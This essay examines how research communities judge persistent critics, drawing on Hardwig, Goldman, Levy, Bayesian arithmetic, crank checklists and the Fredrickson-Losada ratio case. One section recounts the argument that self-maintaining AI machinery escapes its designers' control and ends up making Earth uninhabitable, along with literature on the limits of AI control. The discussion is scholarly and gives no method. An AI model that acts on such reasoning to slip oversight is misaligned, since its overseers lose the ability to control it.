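# How research communities judge whether a persistent critic is right, confused or motivated

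## The problem of judging criticism one cannot check

Many research fields have a critic who says, year after year, that a respected theorem, experiment, statistical method or whole programme of work is wrong. Its authors have replied, often more than once, but the criticism has continued. Editors, funders, students, journalists and researchers in neighbouring fields have to decide what to make of the dispute, though most of them cannot follow the technical argument. How they can still judge sensibly is a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another.

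In an invented but ordinary case, a mathematics department will hold a hiring vote on Thursday. One candidate's reputation rests on a theorem from six years ago. A mathematician at another university maintains that a lemma in the proof is false and has posted three notes saying so, two of which the candidate has answered. One member of the hiring committee, who works in a different branch of mathematics, has read the whole exchange and found both sides fluent, but cannot tell which is correct.

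The mathematician who disputes the proof is the *critic*. The theorem, or its author, is the *target*. The committee member is an *onlooker*, someone who must take a view on the dispute but cannot check the technical argument. Criticism is *persistent* when the critic repeats it over months or years after the target or others have answered it. Onlookers tend to conclude that the critic is *right*, *confused* (the criticism rests on a mistake) or *motivated* (the criticism is driven by an interest such as money, a rival theory or a grudge).

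A critic can be both right and motivated, because "right" describes the claim and "motivated" describes why someone makes it. A scientist defending a rival theory has a reason to search a competitor's paper for errors, and may therefore find one that friendlier readers missed. A critic's motive doesn't settle whether the criticism is correct, and neither does the lack of a visible one. A critic can't be both confused and right about the same claim, but someone who raises five objections can be right about one and confused about the other four. The scientists being criticized also have an interest in the dispute, because the result is theirs.

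### Specialists are onlookers too

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that everyone, including trained scientists, faces the problem of judging claims they cannot check. He considers a person, B, who has no evidence for a proposition but has good reasons to think that someone else, A, does. Hardwig holds that B can rationally believe the proposition. B's reasons are about A, and in particular about whether A has carried out the necessary inquiry, so they add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

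Hardwig's main example is a short physics article from the early 1980s, with 99 authors, reporting a measurement of how readily a beam of photons produces charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five regional groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 relevant ones. The group that handled about a third of the data spent about 60 person-years analyzing it. According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

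Hardwig adds that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. Much of a field's acceptance of a result rests on trust in other people's work, so even if hundreds of specialists rely on it, few may have checked it. A persistent critic who has gone through the proof line by line, or rerun the analysis, may be one of those few, though the critic may also have done it badly.

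When experts agree, Hardwig says the layperson should defer to them, even if the layperson's own objection still seems good, because only the experts can tell whether it is. When the experts disagree, he says the layperson must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, arrive at a belief "on some admittedly nonrational basis". He allows in a footnote that a ranking of the experts, if one is available, could break the tie. This advice is not enough for the committee member, who has to vote.

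### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) took up the case of divided experts, which he named the novice/two-expert problem. Two putative experts contradict each other, and the problem is whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can be justified in giving one of them more credence. A specialist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with his or her own, but a novice has no opinions in the domain worth using. Goldman nevertheless thinks Hardwig gave up too early. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Similarly, a novice may lack all of an expert's reasons and yet have reasons to think that this expert's case is better than the opponent's. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons.

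Goldman begins with the arguments that the experts exchange. Most of the premises will be *esoteric*, his word for statements whose truth the novice cannot determine, so the novice cannot judge the arguments directly. The novice can sometimes judge how the experts perform in the debate. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, and the other never manages to rebut anything, Goldman takes that as an inconclusive sign of the first expert's greater expertise. Quick and smooth answers are weaker evidence, because coaching produces them too.

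Goldman's next source of evidence is the opinions of further experts, which he would count only insofar as they are at least partly independent of one another. David Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes this principle. Goldman treats credentials and ratings as a kind of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. His fourth source is interests and biases, which are often the easiest for an outsider to find out about. He cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder to spot, and it also undermines agreement as evidence.

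Track record is the last of the five, and Goldman suspects it is the best. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past claims even when they cannot assess the present ones, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and *exoteric*, open to anyone, at another. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everybody in Santa Fe will know on the day. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things in advance must have some way of knowing that others lack. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for. However, a juror cannot go and collect the track records of two expert witnesses, and Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

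His two experts also start with equal standing, which a critic and a target seldom have. The target usually has the publication, the citations and more allies, so agreement and credentials favour the target before anybody has read the criticism. That is a reasonable starting point, but they would favour the target even when the critic is right, and an onlooker who considers nothing else will never side with a critic of an accepted result.

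### The objection that such signs fail when people need them

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that a sensible person uses all five signs. But he denies that they can help someone who does not already know whom to trust, because applying any of them properly takes the expertise that a novice lacks. A well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly. When most experts are against them, dissenters say that the majority is herding, and to judge that charge an outsider would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to defer to one another, which varies even between subfields. Long disputes tend to have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners whom the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway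 called merchants of doubt. When their interests are questioned, climate sceptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Even a good track record can leave the main question open, as when new brake pads work and the customer learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

Levy argues that, in practice, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust people with university degrees, while someone who trusts other institutions will trust whomever those institutions endorse, and may be just as conscientious about checking. A person who starts with bad sources will therefore use the criteria to collect more bad sources. Levy compares a novice who still tries to adjudicate to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgment in another. If trespassing makes an expert's verdict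 unreliable, he argues, a novice's verdict can hardly be more reliable.

With persistent criticism, the hardest part of this problem is a selection effect. When a track record is clear to everyone, the dispute ends. As Levy puts it, "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". The disputes that last for years are the ones people couldn't settle using the easy signs, so an onlooker who arrives in year six should expect those signs to conflict or to be disputed themselves.

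Levy's concessions weaken the objection somewhat. He says that reminders to check credentials or funding can help people who already trust well, and most onlookers inside a research community presumably do. The committee member trusts universities and journals in general and doubts only one lemma. Levy also grants in a footnote that choosing between two offered answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, since the chooser can build on whatever the disputing experts agree about. And many of his examples come from disputes in which one side had the means to imitate the signs of expertise, with parallel institutions and prizes. A lone researcher with a complaint about one paper rarely has such institutions or prizes.

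Simpson and Handfield (2025) later attacked a claim they found in Levy's earlier book *Bad Beliefs*, that it is rational to defer unquestioningly to putative authorities. In his reply, Levy conceded that deference must be critical and that novices should not trust apparent experts just because they are apparent experts. But novices need some basis for deferring critically, and it is hard to see what that could be except signs of roughly Goldman's kind.

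In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann rejects most of the proposed signs of expertise. He says that a quack may argue as well as an expert, and that usable track records exist only in some predictive sciences, which leaves out mathematics and history. His remaining rule is to treat members of the scientific community as minimally expert, unless it emerges that the community has broken its own standards, and then to follow any large consensus among them. This is probably good advice on most questions, but it is nearly useless for judging a persistent critic of an accepted result, because following it means rejecting the critic every time, even when the critic is right. The rule supplies a starting probability, which has to be revised using other evidence.

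If the criteria only extend existing trust, they leave open how trust begins. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) give a partial answer with a simulation in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*. They modelled each of 376 people as an agent, using the probabilities those people had assigned to 1,200 general-knowledge statements, half of them true. Each agent has an urn that starts with one ticket for every agent, itself included. In each round, an agent picks a statement, draws a ticket, and compares the drawn agent's probability with its own once the true answer is revealed. It then adds a ticket for whichever of the two did better, or for itself if they tied. No agent is labelled an expert, and none looks up past scores. Over as many as 1,000 rounds, the agents still came to consult the better judges more often, and did so faster when they pooled their tickets in a common urn. Douven and Kriegeskorte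 describe how trust can arise, but leave open when it is justified. Their simulation also depends on the true answer being revealed in every round, whereas in a six-year dispute over a lemma it has not been revealed.

Little is known about how real people would fare. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, note that there is no systematic empirical account of how novices choose between experts. The closest work they find is Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages in general. He describes habits much like those on Goldman's list, such as weighing a source's past performance, its incentives and the majority view, though people depart from them in systematic ways, often along social and cultural lines. This fits Levy's claim that people on all sides already use the criteria.

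However, Levy's selection argument wrongly treats the evidence as fixed. Disputes that run for years keep producing new events that onlookers could not have used earlier, and anyone can see some of them. For example, the target may issue a correction, a third party may rerun the analysis, or a prediction may fall due. Such events can help an onlooker without settling the dispute. Raising the estimated chance that the critic is right from one in five to two in three is often enough to change a vote.

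### What persistence itself shows

Many onlookers treat a critic's persistence as evidence in itself. The critic's friends take it as a sign that the critic knows they are right, while the target's friends take it as a sign of obsession. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much persistence supports either reading. One multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. How far the evidence shifts the probabilities depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

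The rule requires explanations that do not overlap, so in this calculation "motivated" means motivated and wrong, and a critic who is both motivated and right counts as right. The figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the onlooker starts with a 20% probability that the critic is right, 50% that the critic is confused and 30% that the critic is motivated, and the target of the criticism then publishes a rebuttal. Critics who are right carry on with probability 0.6, since some tire or have other work to do. Confused critics carry on with probability 0.3, because a good answer clears up many confusions. Motivated critics carry on with probability 0.8, because the rebuttal does not change their motive.

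| Explanation | Start | Probability of persisting after a rebuttal | After persistence | Probability that the target concedes a specific error | After the concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 0.6 | 24% | 0.5 | 66% |
| Confused | 50% | 0.3 | 29% | 0.05 | 8% |
| Motivated (and wrong) | 30% | 0.8 | 47% | 0.1 | 26% |

The products for persistence are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.24, which add up to 0.51, so the chance that the critic is right is 0.12 divided by 0.51, or about 24%. That is almost unchanged. Persistence mainly makes it more likely that the critic is motivated and less likely that the critic is confused. An onlooker who concludes from years of persistence that the critic is motivated may be right, but has learned almost nothing about whether the theorem is true.

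In this example, critics who are wrong, taking both kinds together, persist with probability 0.49, against 0.6 for those who are right. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so persistence is only weak evidence that a critic is right, and under other assumptions it could be evidence against. If critics who are right persisted with probability 0.4, the 24% would be 17%; at 0.9 it would be 32%. Further rounds do not help much either. With the table's probabilities, a critic who has carried on after two rebuttals is right with probability 23%, and after five with probability 14%. The arithmetic probably exaggerates the drop by round five, because it treats each round as an independent test, and people who have carried on once tend to do it again whatever their reasons.

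Suppose the target now concedes a specific error, for instance that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose also that the probability of such a concession is 0.5 if the critic is right (not every target admits an error), 0.05 if the critic is confused and 0.1 if the critic is motivated and wrong. The concession then raises the chance that the critic is right from 24% to 66%, a likelihood ratio of about 6. The lack of a concession is weaker evidence against the critic, and lowers the chance from 24% to about 14%.

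A concession is such strong evidence because it comes from the party who has the most to lose and can follow the argument, and because the onlooker only has to read it. It also avoids much of Levy's objection, since critic and target now agree on the point and nobody has to judge between them. How far the probability rises depends on what the target concedes. Most long papers contain slips, and authors will admit a trivial one to almost anybody. If targets made such admissions with probability 0.4 even to critics who were wrong, the 66% would fall to 28%. The committee member would learn far more from a sentence in the candidate's second reply granting that the lemma fails without an extra hypothesis than from a fourth note by the critic.

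## Deciding whether to read the criticism at all

Before weighing any of this evidence, someone who receives a criticism has to decide whether to read it. Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* describes a typical case from January 2008. People had asked Aaronson, who works on the theory of computation, about a preprint that claimed a fast method for the graph isomorphism problem (deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes). He replied that if he read all such papers he would have no time for anything else, and that this one somehow didn't cross his threshold of plausibility. Three commenters said the paper looked good. It turned out to contain an error, and the author, whom Aaronson calls a serious mathematician with an interesting approach, retracted the claim. One reader of the blog credited László Babai, who had set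 everything else aside to study the paper, with finding the flaw.

Most arguments that look like crankery are unsound, though there seems to be no good count of the exceptions. Aaronson asks how a specialist can tell within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. If he is too strict, people will remember him as the "hidebound reactionary" who missed a new Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, but if he is too lenient he will spend his life proofreading crackpots' work.

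### What the checklists detect

John Baez's *The Crackpot Index*, an earlier list from 1998, is a half-joking system of penalty points for new theories of physics. It gives 1 point for a statement that is widely agreed to be false, 2 for a vacuous one, 3 for a logically inconsistent one, and 5 for sticking to such a statement after careful correction. Inventing a term without properly defining it adds 10 points, as does opening with the number of years one has worked on the theory. Comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40, as does alleging a conspiracy of the scientific establishment. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming to have a revolutionary theory while giving no concrete testable predictions.

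The logician Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, thought Baez's index a pretty good measure and noticed how few points it gives for inconsistency. Authors would have to contradict themselves fourteen times to score more than they would for one comparison with Galileo. A note to *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, a reprint of the index, attributes Baez's skill at spotting crackpots to his long service as a moderator of the newsgroup sci.physics.research. The weights make sense for that job, because a moderator can easily spot a mention of Galileo but has to follow a theory to find a contradiction in it.

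The index therefore mostly measures how an author gets along with the field. A critic who is right and has been ridiculed for years scores 20 points for mentioning the ridicule. Anyone who disputes a respected result also scores at least 1 point, because most people agree that the critic's central statement is false. But a critic who says only that somebody else's lemma fails has no theory to boast about, and will score close to zero whether or not the lemma fails.

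Aaronson's signs are closer to a paper's content. He considers only what a reader can infer from the text and deliberately leaves out the author's identity, because he sees a danger of elitism in judging by it. Apart from the three names in the first row, the last column below is a judgement about what each sign would catch by mistake.

| Sign | What it detects | Sound work it could reject |
|---|---|---|
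| Not written in TeX, mathematicians' usual typesetting software | An author outside the field's habits | Papers by David Deutsch, Lov Grover and Cliff Taubes |
| Misunderstands the question | A solution to some other problem | A good case that the usual question is badly posed |
| Would prove something much stronger, perhaps false | An argument that proves too much | A result stronger than anyone expected |
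| Conflicts with a known impossibility result and doesn't mention it | An error that must be somewhere | A real way round the known result, badly explained |
| Turns to weasel words by the end | A gap between claim and proof | A useful practical method with an inflated abstract |
| Goes into technicalities without a new idea | Routine steps that others have surely tried | A short counterexample |
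| Doesn't build on earlier work | Ignorance of the field | A discovery by someone trained elsewhere |
| Spends pages on standard material | An author who doesn't know the audience | A paper for readers from two fields |
| Dwells on practical or philosophical importance | Salesmanship | A result that does matter outside mathematics |
| Uses techniques too weak for the problem | A missing hard step | An elementary proof that experts overlooked |

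Aaronson reports that the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though it probably catches fewer now that language models can typeset anything on request. The third and fourth signs are much better because they are nearly refutations. Suppose an argument that one class of logic puzzles takes exponential time to solve would work equally well for an easier class with a known fast method. The argument must be wrong, and the reader doesn't need to find the error. The graph isomorphism preprint had a similar problem. Aaronson links to an argument that its approach, if sound, would also have settled P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, with the answer few experts expect.

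Aaronson calls the last sign the slipperiest but, in many cases, the decisive one. He compares it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you are more likely in Chinatown. Experts can still disagree about whether a paper's methods are strong enough for its result. One commenter said that the celebrated proof that a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime would have failed the sixth, seventh and tenth signs. Aaronson disagreed. On first reading he had seen a big new idea in it, a reason nobody had thought of it earlier, and serious use of earlier number theory. He recognized these because he knew the field, so Levy's objection applies to checklists too, since an outsider can apply the weak signs but needs expertise to apply the strong ones.

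*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) recommends such tests "at least for an initial screen", after the failure of two well-publicized proofs, Deolalikar's on P versus NP and Gerhard Opfer's on the Collatz conjecture, a simple-looking puzzle about repeated arithmetic. The tests are good for little more than initial screening, since Aaronson says that a correct paper can fail several of his ten signs, particularly the last five, and that a wrong one can pass them all.

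Both lists are also aimed at people who announce a discovery, so some of the signs are unreliable for people who report an error. Proving a famous conjecture usually takes a new idea and powerful techniques, but refuting a lemma may take only one counterexample and half a page of algebra. The sign about proving too much still applies. If the critic's objection to the lemma would also refute three textbook theorems that nobody doubts, the objection is probably wrong. The notes in the hiring case, which state that a particular lemma is false, would pass both lists easily.

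### The dispute over substrate-needs convergence

The choice is harder when the criticism is long, unconventional and directed at a whole field. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, argues that nobody can keep advanced AI safe in the long run. If he is right, alignment research, which tries to give AI systems goals that suit people, cannot succeed. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the AI Safety Camp training programme, has pressed this argument for years on alignment researchers' forums.

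The argument that Landry and Ellen call *substrate-needs convergence* concerns machinery that can maintain itself without human help. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets it out in nine steps and treats a superintelligent AI as a population of components. No system can sense, predict and correct everything it affects, so machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will change in unforeseen ways. Some changes will make components better at persisting and spreading, and natural selection will favour those components whatever goals the designers chose. The fifth step is that holding the original goals in place against this pressure would take more control than any system can have. Artificial hardware also needs conditions that kill living things, such as the temperatures and chemicals used to make silicon wafers, and self-sufficient machines would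 not depend on the biosphere as human industry does. The conclusion is that, over the long run, these machines would make the Earth uninhabitable, even if they began with good values.

Ellen and some of the commenters agree that the fifth step is the crux. The summary supports that step by comparing two physical systems. In a gas, errors in predicting single atoms average out, but with three bodies orbiting one another, a tiny error grows until the prediction is worthless. The world may be more like the three bodies. One commenter replied that small errors need not compound until a system fails, and that people already run some systems with very low failure rates. The summary claims only that the argument is plausible, whereas Landry claims that one can know today, with complete certainty, that alignment is impossible.

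Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, read an essay that someone had linked in support of the impossibility claim. He wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He said he had read it only lightly and would not go deeper. He allowed that the reaction might reflect a blind spot of the scientific community, in which case the next step was a clearer explanation. Several of his reasons could have come from a checklist: the claim of certainty, an undefined technical term, comparisons with Galois theory and Gödel's theorem, and the use of "proof" for an informal argument. Another commenter objected to the last reason, saying that people of all kinds call informal arguments proofs, so the habit does little to distinguish cranks from anyone else. Christiano answered that people usually mean an argument they expect could be turned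 into a proof, and that the essay's argument was not even that kind of object. Ellen later stopped using the word.

Christiano also made a better objection, another instance of Aaronson's third sign. He said the essay's point about unpredictable long-run effects applies just as well to having a child. Ellen replied that AI hardware, unlike a child, needs conditions in which humans cannot live. This distinguishes the two cases, but it relies on the step about physical needs and does nothing to support the fifth step. Christiano's decision about how to spend his own time seems hard to fault. But it gives everyone else only one reader's forecast, after a few pages, of how scientists would react to the prose, and little evidence about whether machinery can keep its goals.

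Other people used Christiano's sentence as more than that. When Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) asked for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the researcher Thomas Kwa replied that he was 90% sure Landry's writing was obvious crankery. He quoted the sentence and pointed to a post that readers had voted down to −46. Ellen asked him to judge the answer Christiano had received. Kwa said he didn't understand it and had no idea whether it was reasonable. He said he hadn't read Landry's own work because it was hard to read and he put the chance that it was crankery at "90%+".

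This is partly circular, since the estimate is the reason for not reading the text, and not reading it leaves the estimate untested. But Kwa did not need to understand the text to be 90% confident. If one such argument in twenty is sound, that base rate alone lets a person be 95% confident that the next one is unsound before reading it. Christiano's sentence should not have changed Kwa's estimate much, because Christiano had read little more than Kwa had.

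Kwa also separated the writing from its conclusion, saying that if alignment is impossible, the reason is probably a totally different one. Reaching that conclusion does not by itself make someone a crank. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Kwa's practical question was also whether to fund a camp, not whether Landry is right. A former participant who described Ellen's technical posts as cranky still thought the camp was fantastic and had given it €5,000.

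Ellen responded by asking whether a community should judge a formal argument by social proof, meaning what respected people think of it. He is right that social proof can't make an argument valid or invalid, but strangers can reasonably use it to decide who gets forty hours of their attention. The appeal to formality would also be stronger if readers had a formal argument to check. *formalize the hashiness model of agi uncontainability*, a project description from Ellen's side, says that Landry has formalized his reasoning in computer programs and "precise analytical language", which other researchers cannot readily use, and that no theorem in mathematical notation yet exists. When a reader of the nine-step summary asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, Ellen answered that people first had to grasp the shape of the argument, which took patience and long conversations. He and Landry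 often compare their position with Gödel's. Gödel's methods were also unfamiliar, but he published a proof that specialists could check line by line.

Ellen had a second answer, which I think deserves more credit than it got at the time.

Even someone who is 95% sure that the reasoning is unsound, he said, should consider what it would be worth to learn that alignment efforts will fail. That is a good reason for somebody to read the argument, but every author who predicts a catastrophe can offer it, so it doesn't help readers choose which of them to read first. Landry wrote that he had included the phrase about 100% certainty on purpose, to identify people who prefer social signalling to rigorous reasoning. The phrase also turns away careful people who have many other papers to read. Ellen later acknowledged that he should not have shared some of the essays, because they were not polished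 enough and guided readers badly.

Ellen also asked why Anders Sandberg, a researcher with a reputation for quickly understanding almost any academic subject, would be working with Landry if Landry were a crank. This is social proof again, but it is a fair reply to people who had used social proof against Landry. Sandberg's involvement is also better evidence than a bare endorsement (a later section discusses endorsements in general), because he had spent time on the work. According to the project description, conveying one model to him took eight hours of conversation. His involvement is decent evidence that the argument contains something worth studying, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true. Sandberg does not say it is true in his own statement in the project description, where he describes uncontrollability as a thesis and says that analysing it better requires a toy model.

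His proposed model represents both the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned as simple mathematical functions with binary outputs. The functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they mix information. He wants to find out when the alignment system can no longer keep the AI's output within the desired range. One sceptic who had read the proposal expected a respectable but only slightly relevant paper, something like Rice's theorem. That theorem says that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Such a theorem leaves open whether engineers can verify the particular program they have built.

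The project was meant to produce a draft paper within months. The programme of the June 2025 *Limits to Control Workshop* still lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. The paper does not seem to have appeared since. The programme also lists a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" In July 2025, Remmelt's description of the field, *Limits to Control*, still included impossibility theorems among the things that researchers aim to "discover and verify".

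Other people have worked on related questions in standard notation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reviews results from computability and control theory, most of which it finds suggest that unrestricted intelligent systems "may be impossible to control indefinitely". It also describes attempts to design systems that avoid these limits, including a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a formal verifier. These results make Landry's conclusion look more respectable than it did to the forum readers, but they do not supply his fifth step. The readers who turned his essays away have therefore not yet missed a proof, though they have not refuted him.

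### What reading costs

Landry's main book is 517 pages long. Ellen has said that explaining the argument usually fails unless the listener spends at least a fifth as much time on it as he does. Some invented figures help show when a community should spend that much time on a criticism.

Suppose that 5 of 100 unconventional arguments are sound, that a full reading takes 40 hours, and that a reader who meets a sound argument recognizes it half the time. A reader who reads all 100 spends 4,000 hours and recognizes 2.5 sound ones on average, or one per 1,600 hours. A two-hour screen that passes 90% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones takes 200 hours and leaves 4.5 sound and 19 unsound arguments, which take another 940 hours to read. With the screen, the reader spends 1,140 hours and recognizes 2.25 sound arguments on average, or one per 507 hours, approximately.

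The saving depends on the screen passing 90% of sound arguments. If only three of the five sound arguments look conventional, and the screen passes 90% of those but only 10% of the two that look unusual, it passes 2.9 of the five. In a still worse case, nearly all the sound arguments look unusual and the screen passes only one. The pass rate for unsound arguments is 20% throughout the table.

| Screen | Sound arguments passed | Total hours | Discoveries | Hours per discovery |
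|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1,600 |
| Passes 90% of sound arguments | 4.5 | 1,140 | 2.25 | 507 |
| Rejects most unusual ones | 2.9 | 1,076 | 1.45 | 742 |
| Passes only 20% of sound arguments | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |

In the third row, the screen still takes less than half the time of reading everything, but a sound and unusual argument now has a 5% chance of recognition, compared with 45% for a sound and conventional one. In the last row, the screen passes sound and unsound arguments at the same rate, so it is no better than choosing at random, and the community has spent 200 hours running it. With these figures, a screen has to pass about a quarter of the sound arguments before it saves any time per discovery.

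A community would have trouble finding out which row of the table describes it. Even in the last row, someone who went back through the rejected arguments would read 40 of them on average, taking 1,600 hours, before recognizing a sound one. Aaronson remarks that in mathematics the truth comes out sooner or later, so he learns whether his heuristics worked. People who screen arguments about the distant future of AI don't get this feedback, so they have less reason to trust their screening.

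Not everyone has to spend the 40 hours, however. Babai's reading of the graph isomorphism preprint served everybody who had been wondering about it, and a field can also commission an expert review. This only works if people report honestly how much they have read. Anyone who sees the comment "I looked at it for an hour and stopped" knows that the criticism still needs a full reading, but they may take "crankery" to mean that somebody has already done one.

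## Finding a part of the criticism that outsiders can check

An outsider who can't spend 40 hours reading the argument, or couldn't follow it, may still be able to check one part of the criticism in an afternoon. For example, people outside a field can't judge whether its mathematics is nonsense, but they can use a calculator to check a claim that an average on page 6 is impossible with 28 participants.

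An onlooker first lists every statement in the criticism that names a particular number, line, file or example. If there aren't any, the onlooker can ask the critic for one. The onlooker then picks the statement that needs the least expertise to check and, before checking it, writes down what they expect to find if the critic is right and what they expect if the critic is wrong. It is often best to let the critic choose the statement, because if the critic's own favourite example fails, that counts against the critic far more than one bad item in a list of thirty.

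| The critic's complaint | What the onlooker can do | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A general statement is false | Work through one counterexample | The example breaks a condition of the statement |
| A calculation is wrong | Redo it from the published inputs | Rounding, or an input described elsewhere |
| A number cannot occur | Work out which numbers can | The critic misread what the authors measured |
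| Evidence is missing | Open the cited source or data archive | The evidence is in a supplement or another paper |

A counterexample can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole n from 0 to 39, and someone might conjecture that it always does. For n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The committee member in the hiring case can ask the critic for a counterexample to the lemma, and then ask the candidate whether it meets the lemma's conditions. The answers may settle whether the lemma is false as stated, but not how much of the theorem depends on it.

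### How Fredrickson and Losada arrived at 2.9013

In 2005, the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada reported in *American Psychologist* that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish otherwise. They said that the lower figure holds for individuals, couples and groups of any size. Eight years later, Nick Brown, then a part-time master's student, joined the mathematical physicist Alan Sokal and the psychologist Harris Friedman to examine where it came from. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced it through two earlier papers to the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of the circulation in a heated fluid:

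$$\frac{dX}{d\tau} = -\sigma X + \sigma Y$$

$$\frac{dY}{d\tau} = rX - Y - XZ$$

$$\frac{dZ}{d\tau} = -bZ + XY$$

Each equation gives the rate at which one quantity changes over rescaled time τ. In Lorenz's model, X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, while σ, b and r are fixed numbers that depend on the fluid and its flow. Losada redefined X as the balance between asking questions and advocating a view, Y as the balance between talk about others and talk about oneself, and Z as "emotional space". Getting from there to 2.9013 takes only a few steps.

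1. In Losada's laboratory, observers behind one-way mirrors coded what 60 business teams of eight people said in meetings. Losada counted the statistically significant links between members' behaviour, and reported averages of 32 for high-performing teams, 22 for medium ones and 18 for low ones. He set r equal to this count without justifying the choice.
2. He set σ = 10 and b = 8/3. Barry Saltzman had picked these values for illustration in a 1962 paper on fluids, and Lorenz had kept them.
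3. Losada and his co-author Heaphy (2004) observed that the holes in the butterfly-shaped plots of the solutions lie at Z = r − 1. To turn this into a ratio of positive to negative remarks, they subtracted 16, the value of Z at which they had started the simulation, and divided by b. The ratio is then (r − 17)/b.
4. With these settings, steady flow in the Lorenz model becomes unstable when r passes σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), which is 470/19, or about 24.7368. Fredrickson and Losada equated flourishing with the chaotic motion beyond that point.
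5. Putting 24.7368 into the formula gives (24.7368 − 17) ÷ 8/3 = 2.9013. The exact value is 441/152.

Nothing about human emotions determines the 10, the 8/3 or the 16. The starting value doesn't belong in the formula, because a simulation of the chaotic motion settles into the same long-run pattern from almost any start. Brown and colleagues remark that if people had eight fingers on each hand, Saltzman might have chosen σ = 16, which would make the critical ratio 4.17. The last three rows below apply the same formula to other values.

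| σ | b | Starting value | "Critical" ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8/3 | 16 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 8/3 | 16 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 3 | 16 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 8/3 | 10 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 8/3 | 20 | 1.40 |

For the three kinds of team, Losada and Heaphy reported ratios of 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363, very close to the 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 that the formula gives. But a straight line has two adjustable numbers, a slope and an offset, and there were only three points to fit. Brown and colleagues concluded that Losada and Heaphy had chosen the offset and scaling afterwards to reproduce the observations.

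### What a psychologist could have questioned

Most psychologists could not have derived the 24.7368, but they could have looked up a citation. Fredrickson and Losada wrote that Losada had matched the model's output to the teams' data with a statistical test, significant at p < .01. According to Brown and colleagues, neither of the earlier papers mentions such a test, and none of the three shows the teams' emotions changing over time, as the equations are supposed to describe. This was probably the best check available to an outsider, because it takes an hour in a library and the result is hard to explain away.

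The formula also gives impossible numbers. Brown and colleagues tentatively infer that Losada counted links from each person to each other person, so a team of eight can have up to 56 links and a couple at most two. For two links the formula gives (2 − 17) ÷ (8/3), or about −5.6, but the ratio of positive to negative remarks can't be below zero. The same formula was supposed to yield a threshold for couples. Even the low-performing teams, with 18 links, were only just above the 17 at which the ratio reaches zero.

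A reader who did not want to check the arithmetic could still have asked why a single figure from business meetings, given to five digits, should hold for every age, sex and culture. Losada's 1999 paper did not give the participants' ages or sexes, or discuss how being watched might have affected them.

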